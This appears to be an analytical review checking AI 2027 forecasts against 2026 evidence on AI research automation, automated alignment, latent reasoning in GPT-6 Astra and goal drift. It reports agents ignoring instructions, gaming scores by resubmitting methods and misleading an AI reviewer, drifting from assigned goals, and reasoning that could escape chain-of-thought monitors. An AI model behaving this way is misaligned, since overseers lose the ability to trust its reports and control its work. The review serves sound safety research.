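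These failures suggest that better grading won't be enough to make IDA work on research, since amplification failed here even though the grading worked fairly well. The agents regularly sent their drafts to AI reviewers, which found many of the faults that the human authors later found. Over dozens of rounds, the agent's own review never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats, so the extra effort didn't produce much better work to train on.

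The agents also gradually stopped following instructions about how long to explore, how often to get reviews and how long the paper could be. This is a bad sign for a system that is supposed to pursue its assigned goal for months.

The study covers only two papers. The reviewers knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approaches. Kirgis and colleagues repeated the test on one paper with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software and got similar results. They haven't reported results for newer models such as Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, which might do better.

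Anthropic argues that big new ideas in AI are years apart and that most progress comes from making something larger, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If so, agents that are good engineers but poor at open-ended research could still speed up progress a great deal. The results of Kirgis and colleagues don't contradict this, since their agents did well at the engineering.

### Shares of the work

In September 2026 Anthropic published the R&D Automation Index, which rates its AI research and development tasks on a scale devised by Epoch AI. The scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without people. At AL3 an AI "collaborates", doing large pieces of a task under close direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that Claude led less than 1% of the work in February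 and 26% in August. By August more than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and no measured area was at AL5.

Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings from internal records such as Slack messages, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. The rise may also look more sudden than it was. If Claude was almost able to lead many tasks in February, a modest improvement could have moved all of them from AL3 to AL4.

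OpenAI announced a similar milestone that month. In its post *Research acceleration*, the company says that, by its own measurements, it now has an "automated research intern", though people still set the priorities. It defines this as a system that can do, under human direction, well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

OpenAI's researchers use agents much more than they did. A company chart reproduced by Willison shows the median researcher's daily spending on agents rising from almost nothing in February to about $150 in June and $600 in late August. Willison guesses that the last increase came when staff got access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. The spending indicates how much researchers wanted to use the agents, but the chart doesn't measure what the agents produced.

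Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, calls Anthropic's figures the clearest indication yet that AI can speed up the development of future models. The figures are better evidence of who does the work than of how fast it goes. If the tasks Claude led took no time and everything else went at its old speed, research would be only 1.35 times faster (1/0.74). AI also helps with most of the other work, so research could be speeding up more than that, but the index doesn't measure the speedup.

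### How much faster research goes

*AI 2027* measured the speedup with an *AI R&D progress multiplier*. A multiplier of 1.5 means that a company makes as much algorithmic progress in one week with AI as it would in 1.5 weeks without it. The multiplier accounts for time spent waiting for experiments, so it can be low even if AI writes code very quickly.

The multiplier applies only to progress from better algorithms, which *AI 2027* estimated to be about half of AI progress. The other half comes from more computing power. If that half continues at its normal rate, a multiplier of $m$ makes overall progress about $(m+1)/2$ times as fast, which gives the last column of the table.

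| Date in the story | Progress multiplier | Speed of overall progress |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026, with Agent-1 | 1.5 | 1.25 |
| End of 2026, in the authors' later account | 1.9 | 1.45 |
| January 2027, with Agent-2 | 3 | 2 |
| March 2027, with Agent-3 | 4 | 2.5 |
| June 2027, with an improved Agent-3 | 10 | 5.5 |
| September 2027, with Agent-4 | 50 | 25.5 |

The real multiplier is hard to estimate because most of the evidence comes from asking people how much AI helps them. An Anthropic staff survey cited in early 2026 gave a median coding speedup of 2. In March 2026 the company polled 130 research staff, whose median answer was that they produced four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. In a randomized trial by METR, an organization that measures AI capabilities, experienced open-source developers took longer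 on tasks when they could use the AI tools of early 2025.

Even a correct figure for staff output wouldn't be the progress multiplier, because computing power limits how many experiments a company can run. In a simple model, if AI multiplies the work that staff get done by $L$ and the computing power for experiments stays the same, then

$$m = L^{a}$$

where $a$ is between 0 and 1 and is lower when experiments matter more. With $a = 0.5$, a fourfold rise in output gives a multiplier of 2, and a twofold rise gives 1.4. With $a = 0.3$, the results are 1.5 and 1.2. These values of $a$ are only guesses, but they show that Anthropic's surveys are compatible with AI 2027's 1.5 for early 2026 and also with a clear shortfall.

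AI Futures Project rated this item as behind pace when it graded its predictions for 2025, mainly because it had lowered its estimate of how much AI was helping at the beginning of that year. Suppose it had originally put the multiplier at 1.2 at the start of the year and expected 1.4 by the end, but later decided that the multiplier had gone from 1.0 to 1.2. The increase would be the same as predicted, but the multiplier would end the year at the level where the scenario had it starting. The poor grade therefore doesn't mean that AI's contribution stopped growing.

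One reader replied that METR's trial was the only study with real timings and that everything else was subjective. The reader suspected that the speedup was being underestimated, but thought the uncertainty was very large. That seems right, since the authors' grade is a revised judgment about a speedup that nobody has measured directly.

A speedup could also show up as faster improvement in AI models. METR measures the length of tasks that models can complete by how long those tasks take a skilled person. In April 2025, AI 2027 cited a METR report that this length had doubled every four months since 2024, compared with every seven months before. In June 2026, Anthropic also gave a doubling time of about four months. Between those dates, Claude went from writing a few percent of Anthropic's merged code to writing most of it, with no obvious effect on the doubling time.

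The steady trend is evidence against a very large multiplier, but it doesn't rule out a modest one. A multiplier of 1.5 would make overall progress only 1.25 times as fast, which would be easy to miss in noisy data. The multiplier compares actual progress with what would have happened without AI, so a steady trend is also consistent with a speedup from AI if progress would otherwise have slowed.

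The larger question is whether better models will speed up research enough for the feedback to sustain itself. In a simple model, each improvement in AI speeds up research enough to produce another improvement $r$ times as large. If $r = 0.5$, the total gain is twice the original one ($1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + \ldots = 2$) and the acceleration fades. If $r$ is 1 or more, the acceleration continues until something else limits it.

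*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a paper by Tom Cunningham and eight coauthors, studies feedback of this kind with a series of more detailed models. METR (2026) published a note on the paper by two of the nine. They are least certain about how much better models increase the rate of algorithmic progress, which is what the progress multiplier describes. Shortages of data, computing power or experiments could end an acceleration, as could AI skills that are useful only for AI research. They don't think the evidence for any of these limits is overwhelming, and they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They also call their numerical estimates a very loose first draft, so the paper is a reason to take such an acceleration seriously but doesn't show that one has begun.

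### One model helping to align another

The closest real test of Agent-3's work on Agent-4 comes from Anthropic. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents try to train ten kinds of bad behavior out of other models. These behaviors included deception, giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs, and exploiting a flawed measure of success. Most experiments used Claude Opus 4.8 as the researcher and small open models as the subjects.

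Five agents worked in parallel on each problem for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of earlier research and a list of the team's results, then wrote a short paper describing a new training method. Another AI system checked the agent's code for forbidden shortcuts, such as training on the test questions or copying answers from a stronger model. The agent then trained the subject model for about half an hour, and a separate program scored the result. Each attempt started in a new session, and the agent's only record of what it had already tried was a file of notes.

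For each test, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

$$\text{share} = \frac{\text{new score} - \text{original score}}{1 - \text{original score}}$$

The researchers combined the test results for each problem with a geometric mean, which multiplies the shares of possible improvement together and takes a root. A method that achieved half of the possible improvement on two tests and none on a third would score zero, so agents couldn't do well by fixing a behavior in only one setting. They also disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

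The best method reduced the bad behavior in all ten cases, including on a test the agents had never seen. It also usually worked in longer conversations with Petri, an automated auditor, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. These results are much better evidence than a high score on the original tests, because a method that only taught a model to pass those tests would probably have failed on the others.

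For comparison, 28 researchers averaging two and a half years in AI safety spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the ten problems. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to get ahead. But the researchers couldn't test and improve their ideas before submitting them, whereas the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored methods. Picking the highest of so many noisy scores also exaggerates how good the winner is. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat this as a direct contest. A fairer one would let people run as many experiments as the agents.

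In other runs, the researchers gave the agents a human idea to start from, which didn't improve the results. On problems with clear tests, people seem to help more by designing the tests than by suggesting methods.

Another experiment resembles AI 2027 more closely. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that hadn't yet had most of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet tried over 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best used around 2,400 examples, and the model trained on them scored 65% on a Petri audit of all ten problems. The released Opus 4.8 scored 72%.

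The 65% is less impressive than it looks because Sonnet 5 was trying to raise that same Petri score, whereas the main experiments used Petri as an independent check. The two models were also almost equally capable, while in AI 2027 Agent-4 is far more capable than Agent-3. Nobody tested whether the improvement would last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which ruins Agent-3's good character in the scenario.

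Monitors flagged 39 of the study's 1,601 methods (2.4%) for cheating. In 26 cases, an agent resubmitted the same method hoping to get a higher score by chance, which one agent called "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model." In other cases, agents copied the format of the tests or tried to mislead the AI reviewer. None of the cheating produced a winning method, but the researchers note that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

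A team of AI researchers could also fail without cheating. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, argue that alignment research includes many vague tasks whose results are hard to check. AI systems and people could make the same mistakes on these tasks and become confident that the next model is safe when it isn't. Chen and colleagues avoided much of this risk by choosing problems that already had good tests. Their success is little evidence of how AI systems would do on a problem that nobody has a test for, such as a goal that a model reveals only after months of work.

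### Help with training and control over it

AI help in training is on schedule or ahead of it where the evidence is good enough to judge. AI 2027's claim for late 2025, that developers would use AIs to teach a model its rules, was already true when the scenario came out, as AI 2027 acknowledges, so it deserves little credit as a forecast. The claims for 2027 are *not yet due*. Leading companies don't appear to publish how much computing power they spend on generating data compared with updating weights, so the claim about Agent-2's datacenters may never be possible to check. There is also no public demonstration, with independently confirmed gains, of IDA working over repeated rounds on tasks that have no checkable answer.

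Sonnet 5's work on Opus 4.8 is an early counterpart to Agent-3's role in aligning Agent-4. But that work was an experiment on one version of Opus 4.8, and Anthropic aligned the released version with its own production training. For the prediction to come true, a company would have to rely on one model to do a large share of the work of testing and correcting a successor that the company actually uses.

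The prediction that an AI will control the training of its successor is also *not yet due*, and there is much less evidence for it. In Chen and colleagues' study, people chose the problems, tests, computing budget and rules, and the agents that cheated did so to get higher scores. Nothing suggests that they were trying to give the other models goals of their own. A model could also unintentionally pass on traits through the data it generates, but this would be influence over a successor, not control.

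People increasingly depend on other AI systems to control this work. Raj reports that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's most-used internal platform at any one time in August 2026. Automatic monitors checked every action before it happened. They made more than a billion decisions that month and blocked about one action in 47,000, or at least 21,000 in total. A second system flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for further review, and people saw about 50 of them. If an agent started to steer its successor's training, an AI monitor would probably have to notice it first.

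## Latent reasoning up to GPT-6 Astra

The monitors that check AI agents depend heavily on the text that agents write while they work, and latent reasoning produces no text. *AI 2027* predicted neuralese, a form of latent reasoning, for March 2027. In September 2026, the press reported that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's new flagship model, repeats part of its internal computation before it writes each token. Researchers began to argue about whether this was neuralese.

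### How much a token leaves out

*AI 2027* estimated that neuralese could pass on over 1,000 times more information than a token, which carries about 16.6 bits. The ratio depends on the width of the vector. GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, has a width of 6,144, according to Sebastian Raschka, who writes about the design of language models. If each number takes up 16 bits, the ratio is

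$$\frac{6{,}144 \times 16}{16.6} = \frac{98{,}304}{16.6} \approx 5{,}900$$

so the model would need about 5,900 tokens of text to match the capacity of one vector.

Capacity is only an upper limit, because much of a vector may be redundant or noisy and the model has to learn to put something useful in it. Attention also links the steps, but it can't carry information from a late layer back to an early one. Suppose the battery agent's suspicion that a sensor is faulty first appears in layer 70. On the next token, layers above 70 can use that suspicion, but layer 5 can't until the agent has written something like "check the sensor".

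### Why vectors are slow to train

Neuralese is slow to train because the model can no longer process all of a document's tokens in parallel. For a document of 4,000 tokens and a model with 78 layers, such as GLM-5.2, ordinary training needs 78 layer steps in sequence, while passing vectors from token to token needs 4,000 × 78 = 312,000. The amount of arithmetic is about the same, but the chips would be idle most of the time.

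Reinforcement learning suffers less from this, because the model already has to write its attempts one token at a time. A company could therefore pretrain a model normally and add vectors afterwards. *AI 2027* expected a growing share of post-training to help make neuralese worthwhile by April 2027. If that share grows from 10% to 50% of the same total, the model gets five times as much practice at thinking in vectors, and the remaining pretraining is as efficient as before.

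### Coconut and Huginn

The scenario illustrated neuralese with a figure from the Coconut paper, which Hao and colleagues at Meta published in 2024. The Coconut method feeds a model's final vector straight back into its first layer, so reasoning can continue through many steps without text.

Coconut also changes how the model learns. In an ordinary model, picking a word interrupts the calculation that traces an error back through the network. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, explains that in Coconut the training algorithm can trace a wrong answer back through the vectors and adjust them. The adjustments make each vector more useful to the next step, but nothing in the process favors vectors that a person could understand.

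Geiping and colleagues took a different route in 2025 with Huginn, a model with 3.5 billion weights. Raschka describes its layout: two opening layers, four middle layers that the model repeats, and two closing layers. With $r$ loops, each token passes through

$$2 + 4r + 2$$

layers, which comes to 36 with 8 loops, 132 with 32 and 260 with 64. Each loop receives the previous loop's vector and the output of the opening layers, so the original input stays available throughout.

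The researchers chose the number of loops at random during training, so Huginn can run with different numbers of loops later. It can also stop looping on a token when another loop barely changes its prediction. Its performance on a test of everyday common sense mostly leveled off after about eight loops, while its performance on school mathematics and programming improved with more.

For each token, Huginn runs all its loops and then picks a word as usual, and the next token starts from that word. Huginn can still write a chain of thought, but it does more computation before each word. Coconut instead carries a vector from the end of one step to the start of the next.

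Loops avoid most of the training slowdown that *AI 2027* described. All the tokens in a document can go through the first loop together, then the second, so looping all 78 layers twice takes 156 sequential steps rather than 312,000. This is probably a major reason looped models reached products before anything like Coconut did.

### What loops added in 2026

Nanbeige4.2-3B, an open model from July 2026, passes each token through the same 22 layers twice. It does about as much computing as a model with 44 different layers but stores half as many layer weights. According to Raschka, its developers found that a third pass brought only small gains and made training slower and less stable.

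Estimates of how much computing power loops save vary. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model could make future*, cites studies in which looped models matched standard ones with 50% to 90% less computing power. SMELT, a September 2026 study, estimated that loops reduced the training needed for the same quality by only 6.8% to 18%. It compared looped and ordinary models of up to 54 billion weights that had about the same number of weights, memory needs and computing power per token. SMELT is probably a better guide to what a large company would gain, because it matched the two designs on these measures. A saving of that size would be worth having on a very expensive training run, but it wouldn't transform what a model can do.

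Loops also help more with some tasks than with others. The Decoder's *Math needs thinking time, everyday knowledge needs memory* describes a German experiment on a model with 12 layers and about 200 million weights. When each layer could repeat its work up to three times, the model scored 22% higher in mathematics but hardly any higher on everyday knowledge. It also beat an ordinary 36-layer model that used the same amount of computation by 6.4% in mathematics. This fits Huginn's results. Repeating a layer can help a model work something out, but it can't supply a fact its weights don't contain.

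Digisensus' *Looping transformers on the most popular open-source models* suggests that a model has to train with loops before it can use them well. In October 2026, the small Lithuanian company repeated some of the middle layers in two Qwen3.8 models without retraining them. None of the dozens of settings it tried improved scores on a broad knowledge test by more than chance would explain. Loops help least with knowledge, so the result doesn't rule out gains on other tasks.

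The research closest to the scenario's idea is the full-bandwidth transformer of August 2026. At each step it combines the previous token's final vector with the token the model has just picked, so the model carries both vectors and text forward, as Agent-3 does. Raschka reports that a version with a billion weights wrote shorter reasoning on mathematics problems without losing accuracy. This result is early and fragile, because the shortening disappeared after the model was trained to follow instructions, and the researchers didn't check whether a larger ordinary model would have the same effect.

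### What OpenAI has confirmed about Astra

About two days before Astra's release, the technology publication The Information reported that the model uses "recurrent depth", another name for loops. If the report is right, Astra resembles Huginn rather than Coconut. It would pass its vectors through the same layers repeatedly within each token, and a written token would still separate one step from the next.

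OpenAI has confirmed much less. Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, replied that the depth of the company's current frontier models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". Raschka thinks Astra very likely has loops, but points out that Pachocki's statement would also fit a model with twice as many ordinary layers as GPT-4. The training section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes reinforcement learning and a long chain of thought, but does not mention recurrence.

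Other reports come closer to confirming this. Kahn reported that Pachocki and several colleagues complained that The Information had caused undue alarm, because OpenAI had limited its use of loops to keep the model's reasoning legible. If Kahn paraphrased them correctly, they accepted that OpenAI uses loops. In October, Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem* stated as fact that OpenAI had changed its architecture so that models could think for longer before each token.

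In November, Inc. Russia summarized a study in which OpenAI researchers examined how their models had changed from GPT-5 to Astra. The summary lists architecture among the reasons that newer models write out less of their reasoning, along with greater ability, training methods and the wish to save computing power. So OpenAI probably gave its models more depth between tokens. None of these accounts establishes that it used loops, or how many.

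The forum post *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* guesses three or four passes through the layers. It assumes that a looped model has somewhat fewer layers than GPT-4 and, counting repeated passes, is no more than twice as deep. OpenAI has never published GPT-4's layer count. If it was 120, a 60-layer model that ran all its layers four times would be twice as deep as GPT-4.

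### Greenblatt, Shlegeris and Pachocki

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood, was alarmed by how much Astra could do without writing anything. Semafor's *Astra kicks off AI monitoring debate* (2026) quotes him as saying that it seemed able to solve hard competition math problems "entirely in its head". He also worried that OpenAI might have trained Astra to use many loops and limited the number only when running it, in which case OpenAI could easily raise the limit later.

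His colleague Buck Shlegeris and others named in *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* feared that OpenAI had started an industry race toward models with more and more recurrence. Kokotajlo similarly wrote to Pachocki that even if OpenAI went no further, "others might". According to Kahn, Kokotajlo asked Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard with careful technical specifications.

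Pachocki said he wanted to prevent a race of this kind, and blamed "confused reporting" for starting one. He agreed that the ability to monitor written reasoning was fragile and getting worse, but said the causes didn't depend on changes in architecture. This is hard to reconcile with the November study, if Inc. Russia summarized it correctly. He may have meant only that the trend would have continued without those changes.

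Scott Alexander, a co-author of the scenario, explains the argument from total depth in Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese*, using a model of four layers. If the model runs its two middle layers three times, each token passes through eight layers, as in an ordinary eight-layer model. Developers doubled the number of layers from 48 in GPT-2 to 96 in GPT-3 without anyone objecting. For someone worried about hidden plans, the number of steps between written tokens matters, and it makes little difference whether the steps reuse the same weights.

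Raschka adds that a better model naturally uses fewer tokens. GPT-5.6 Luna used 80% more tokens than the larger Sol to reach similar performance, and he doubts that anyone finds Sol much less interpretable for that reason.

These arguments work for a doubling of depth, but less well for any further increases. The depth of open models has barely grown in recent years, so Redwood Research estimates that even a doubling through loops equals years of ordinary growth. Loops are also easier to add than layers, because a developer fixes the number of layers before training starts but can change the number of loops from one run to the next, as in Huginn.

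The main limit on adding more loops is the computing power each one uses, which could instead produce more written tokens. Alexander notes that a company has to find the best balance between the two. Nanbeige's developers stopped at two passes. Models also learned to reason in words partly from human writing, and there is no comparable collection of human thoughts recorded as vectors. If these limits hold for large models, Astra may be near the practical maximum. Nobody outside the leading companies seems to have tested this on models that large.

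There was also disagreement within OpenAI. Around the start of October, the company fired three safety employees, including Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, who had both co-written *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. TNW's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) notes that Pachocki also co-wrote that paper. According to Understanding AI, the three had raised concerns that OpenAI might be giving its models a new ability to hide their thinking. OpenAI said it had fired them for mishandling sensitive information, not for raising safety concerns, but they disputed its account.

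### Counting the steps between words

The argument about Astra would be easier to settle if companies published a measure of hidden reasoning. Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed opaque serial depth to measure this. It is the length of the longest computation a model can do without readable steps.

A model with four layers that writes ten tokens runs 40 layer steps in sequence, but every path reaches a written token after four steps, so the depth is 4. If the model runs all its layers three times before each token, the depth is 12. If it instead passes a vector along for all ten steps, as Coconut does, the depth is 40.

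Redwood Research has proposed its own version, which includes a rule for what counts as readable. Roughly, a model's output counts if the model first learned to produce it by imitating human text, and if its developers haven't turned it into a code for some other kind of data. A company can apply this rule to a planned model before training it. But a garbled chain of thought still counts as readable, so the measure doesn't detect when reasoning becomes harder to follow during training.

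Redwood counts elementary calculations, since "layer" can mean different things in different designs. For a standard transformer with $L$ layers, width $d$ and a context of $n$ tokens, the depth is roughly

$$L\left(4\lceil\log_2 d\rceil + \lceil\log_2 n\rceil + 17\right)$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 78 layers, a width of 6,144 and a context of a million tokens, this gives 78 × (52 + 20 + 17) = 6,942. The table compares that model with two altered versions, using the 4,000-token document from earlier.

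| Design | Layer steps in sequence to train on the document | Redwood's depth over 1,000 steps of reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 78 | 6,942 |
| All layers looped twice | 156 | 13,884 |
| Vectors passed from token to token | 312,000 | 6,942,000 |

Redwood says that no open model that reasons in text has a depth above 17,000, and it would be surprised to find a closed one with more than twice that. The looped version in the table stays within this range, while the version that passes vectors along exceeds it by a factor of about 400. The two columns rise together because both depend on how long the model has to calculate in sequence, so the long chain that makes neuralese expensive to train also makes it hard to oversee.

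Some models carry information from token to token without such a long chain. Kimi K3, a newer model from Moonshot, uses layers that update a running memory at each token. A much shorter parallel calculation gives the same result, so these layers make the model only moderately deeper. Redwood still finds the added depth "somewhat concerning".

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) reports that OpenAI says it didn't intend Astra to write less. Redwood thinks the public evidence is consistent with greater depth being a significant cause. If OpenAI published the depth of both models, outsiders could at least see whether it had increased by much.

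### Three minutes of unwritten reasoning

Depth limits how many steps a model can take in sequence, but not every model uses those steps well. In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, Ward, Gould and Woodruff, with colleagues at Redwood and elsewhere, measured what models can do without writing out their reasoning first. They tested 14 models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.5 in 2026, on 43 benchmarks in areas such as mathematics, programming and general knowledge.

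They then estimated how long each question would take a person with a calculator, pencil and paper. They fitted a curve to each model's success rate and found the human time at which the model answered half the questions correctly. For GPT-5.5 this was about three minutes. The figure had doubled every 373 days, with a 95% interval of 167 to 691 days.

The interval is wide, and some of the human times are estimates by Claude Opus 4.7. But the trend was similar on a second scale, which measured each question by the fewest reasoning tokens that OpenAI's older o3-mini needed to solve it. Without writing out its reasoning, GPT-5.5 could solve questions that took o3-mini about 1,500 tokens, and that figure had doubled every 437 days. Some questions tested memory as well as reasoning, which could overstate how well the models reason without writing. But models trained to reason in text are rarely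 forced to answer at once, so they might do better with more suitable preparation.

On software tasks where models could write out their reasoning, an earlier study found a doubling time of 182 days, about twice as fast. Ward and colleagues attribute most of the gains since GPT-4 to written reasoning. Models kept improving quickly while reasoning in text, which is some evidence against the idea that text was about to become a serious bottleneck.

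Three minutes might be enough for the battery agent to decide how to present an awkward result, but it isn't enough to plan a month of experiments. If the trend continues, models will reach about 7 minutes by 2028 and 25 by 2030.

Ward and colleagues give no figure for Astra. In a newspaper column, *US and China should wake up about working together on AI regulation*, Galetti (2026) mentions the equivalent of about 30 minutes of human calculation but cites no source. That would be ten times GPT-5.5's figure, or more than three years of progress at the usual rate. Greenblatt's remark about competition problems also suggests a higher figure than GPT-5.5's, since hard ones take most people well over three minutes. Neither claim is a measurement, and a large jump wouldn't prove that loops had caused it.

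### The next looped flagship

Z.ai's GLM-5.4 is the company's first flagship model with loops, and Inc. Russia gives more details about the model's design than OpenAI has given about Astra's. GLM-5.4 runs 28 of its layers twice. If it otherwise keeps the 78 layers of GLM-5.2, each token passes through 106 layers, 36% more than before. Z.ai turned an existing base model into a looped one with further training, although Nanbeige's developers had found that training a looped model from scratch worked better.

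In Z.ai's own tests, the loops helped most in mathematics, science and work with long texts. On some benchmarks the model also used 10% to 14% fewer reasoning tokens, because part of the computation moved from the written chain into the loops. Most of the reasoning evidently stayed in text. Z.ai is considering a version that runs more loops on harder problems, and plans to make its next model deeper and much larger.

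Shlegeris and Kokotajlo feared this kind of spread, but OpenAI didn't necessarily cause it. Nanbeige released its looped model in July, before the reports about Astra. Public information doesn't establish whether the best models from Anthropic or Google use loops.

### Does Astra fulfil the prediction?

There is a reasonable case that Astra fits the scenario's prediction. In the scenario, Agent-3 uses neuralese alongside a written chain of thought. If the reports are right, Astra also combines the two, sending vectors back to earlier layers while still writing some of its reasoning. It is a leading company's flagship, and it came out six months before the scenario's date. Semafor's *OpenAI’s new Astra model has private thoughts* (2026) reports that AI safety experts consider it a step toward neuralese. Alexander opened his article by joking that the industry had built what his scenario warned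 about, then asked whether it really was the same.

The case that Astra doesn't fulfil the prediction is stronger. *AI 2027* argued that text carries too little information from one step of reasoning to the next, and loops within a token don't change how much it carries. They add computation before each token, but by Pachocki's account the model's total depth is still at most twice GPT-4's. The prediction requires long stretches of reasoning in vectors, and three or four loops are a short stretch. Astra's high scores on ARC-AGI-3 don't change this, because OpenAI describes the reasoning Astra kept between moves as messages, not vectors.

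The prediction is therefore *not yet due*. Astra probably has a limited form of something like neuralese, but "arrived in another form" would be too generous, because long reasoning still seems to depend on the written chain of thought. The scenario's version also included long-term memory made of vectors, which no leading company is known to have deployed. The outcome of the Metaculus question about the first neuralese model could also depend on how strictly its judges read the term.

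A looped model could still fulfil the prediction without passing vectors between tokens. If OpenAI ran a successor with 50 loops and it used them well, the model could do long stretches of reasoning before writing a word. Allowing an extra month, this would be on schedule if it happened by the end of April 2027. Pachocki has promised more details about Astra's architecture, and the most useful would be the number of loops. Outsiders can also test Astra without waiting for him, because Ward and colleagues' test costs little to run. A score close to three minutes would be good evidence that Astra still needs text for nearly all long reasoning.

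## Whether these mechanisms carry goals forward

Notes, shared memory, and AI-generated training data or grades could each pass on a goal, lose it or change it. Since 2025, researchers have tested this by starting with a known goal or preference and checking what remained of it after a long task, a handover to another agent, or the training of a new model.

### An investment fund under pressure

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had language-model agents manage a simulated investment fund. The system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of the context) set one goal, such as maximizing profit or minimizing the carbon emissions of the companies in the portfolio. Each stock served only one of these goals, so the agent couldn't pursue both with the same money.

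The researchers then pushed the agent toward the other goal over 30 simulated quarters. An agent that was supposed to cut emissions might read about competitors' higher profits and get emails from unhappy shareholders. None of these messages told it to change its goal. If it bought the wrong stocks anyway, it also started to see news stories that praised the fund's strategy.

The drift score compares two runs:

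$$\text{drift} = \phi_b - \phi_e$$

Here $\phi_b$ is the share of its budget that the agent invested in line with its goal when there was no pressure, and $\phi_e$ is the share under pressure. A fall from 80% to 60% gives a score of 0.2.

All four models drifted, including the best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When the prompt only stated the goal, drift scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for the profit goal and from 0.25 to 0.37 for the lower-emissions goal. The models may have somewhat preferred cutting emissions, or the messages in favor of it may have been more persuasive. Drift fell substantially when the prompt also told the agent to pursue only its assigned goal and ignore the other. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept to its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting.

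In a second experiment, agents had to pursue one goal temporarily as a means to another, such as making profits until the fund reached a certain size and then cutting emissions. This is a small version of the process *AI 2027* imagines in Agent-3, where means become ends. The longer the temporary phase lasted, the more the agents drifted afterward.

Arike and colleagues found evidence that agents increasingly copied the patterns in their context as it grew longer. An agent that keeps buying profitable stocks because it bought them the last twenty times has a habit, but hasn't necessarily come to value profit. The habit would disappear with the context unless the agent saved it in its notes.

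### Drift that passes to the next agent

Newer models drift much less under this pressure. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) ran the same simulation with models such as GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, using an even more explicit prompt. Only GPT-4o-mini, an older model included for comparison, showed more than minor drift over 30 quarters.

The researchers then let GPT-4o-mini drift for 30 quarters and had each newer model continue from its transcript for 10 more. Qwen3-235B and non-reasoning Gemini 2.5 Flash kept drifting. With reasoning, Gemini and Sonnet usually seemed to recognize the right goal but had trouble returning to it. GPT-5.1 was the only model that recovered consistently across the stock-trading experiments.

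Some of the failures were only partial. After GPT-4o-mini had spent 32 quarters on a temporary goal, the newer models typically invested new money correctly but didn't sell the old stocks, although their prompt instructions were to use the whole budget. A second simulation, set in an emergency room, showed that inherited drift depended heavily on the setting, so the stock-trading figures may not apply to other jobs.

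A shared memory can create the same situation, because one agent works from a record of what another did. If Monday's battery agent has begun to slant its analysis toward good news, Tuesday's may do the same, even though its weights and instructions haven't changed. A short summary might pass on less of the habit than a full transcript, but Menon and colleagues used transcripts in their handovers.

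Agents can also drift more readily in one direction than another. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) tested programming agents whose system prompts conflicted with values such as privacy and security. The agents increasingly broke their instructions when messages in their environment favored the safety-related value. GPT-5 mini did this most, while Grok Code Fast 1 drifted away from privacy. The most likely explanation is that training had given the models values of their own, which slowly gained influence relative to the instructions.

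In October 2026, *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* still described drift as hard to catch in real time, because it builds up from steps that each look reasonable. It proposes training a second agent to detect drift and correct it while the first is working.

### A preference hidden in numbers

A model can also pick up a preference from training data unrelated to that preference. Cloud and colleagues reported this in 2025 and called it *subliminal learning*. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes their setup. The researchers told a teacher model that it was obsessed with, for example, cats, and had it continue lists of numbers such as "845, 778, 982". They then trained a student model on the numbers. The student sometimes gave answers like "Purrfect! Cats, of course!" when they asked for its favorite animal.

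The size of the effect varies widely. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) found it in eight new kinds of training task, using a small Qwen model. In a summarizing task, a preference for whales passed to the student at a rate close to 100%, while a preference for giraffes didn't pass at all, and the researchers don't know why.

In Cloud and colleagues' experiments, the effect depended on the teacher and student having the same base model. A short calculation shows why this would matter. Suppose both start with the same weights, and the teacher's trait comes from a small change $\Delta$ to them. Let $J$ describe how small changes in the weights affect the model's output on some piece of training data. The teacher's output then differs from the student's by about $J\Delta$. One small training step that brings the student's output closer to the teacher's moves the student's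 weights by $\eta J^{\top}J\Delta$, where $\eta$ is the step size. The overlap between this movement and the teacher's change is

$$\Delta \cdot \left(\eta J^{\top}J\Delta\right) = \eta\,\lVert J\Delta\rVert^{2} \geq 0$$

which is never negative. So even a step on lists of numbers moves the student's weights toward the teacher's, or at worst leaves them no further away in that direction. If the student started with different weights, its $J$ would be different too, and matching the teacher's numbers could move it in any direction. The calculation doesn't say how far the student moves, so it is compatible with whales passing on and giraffes not.

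### How far the effect reaches

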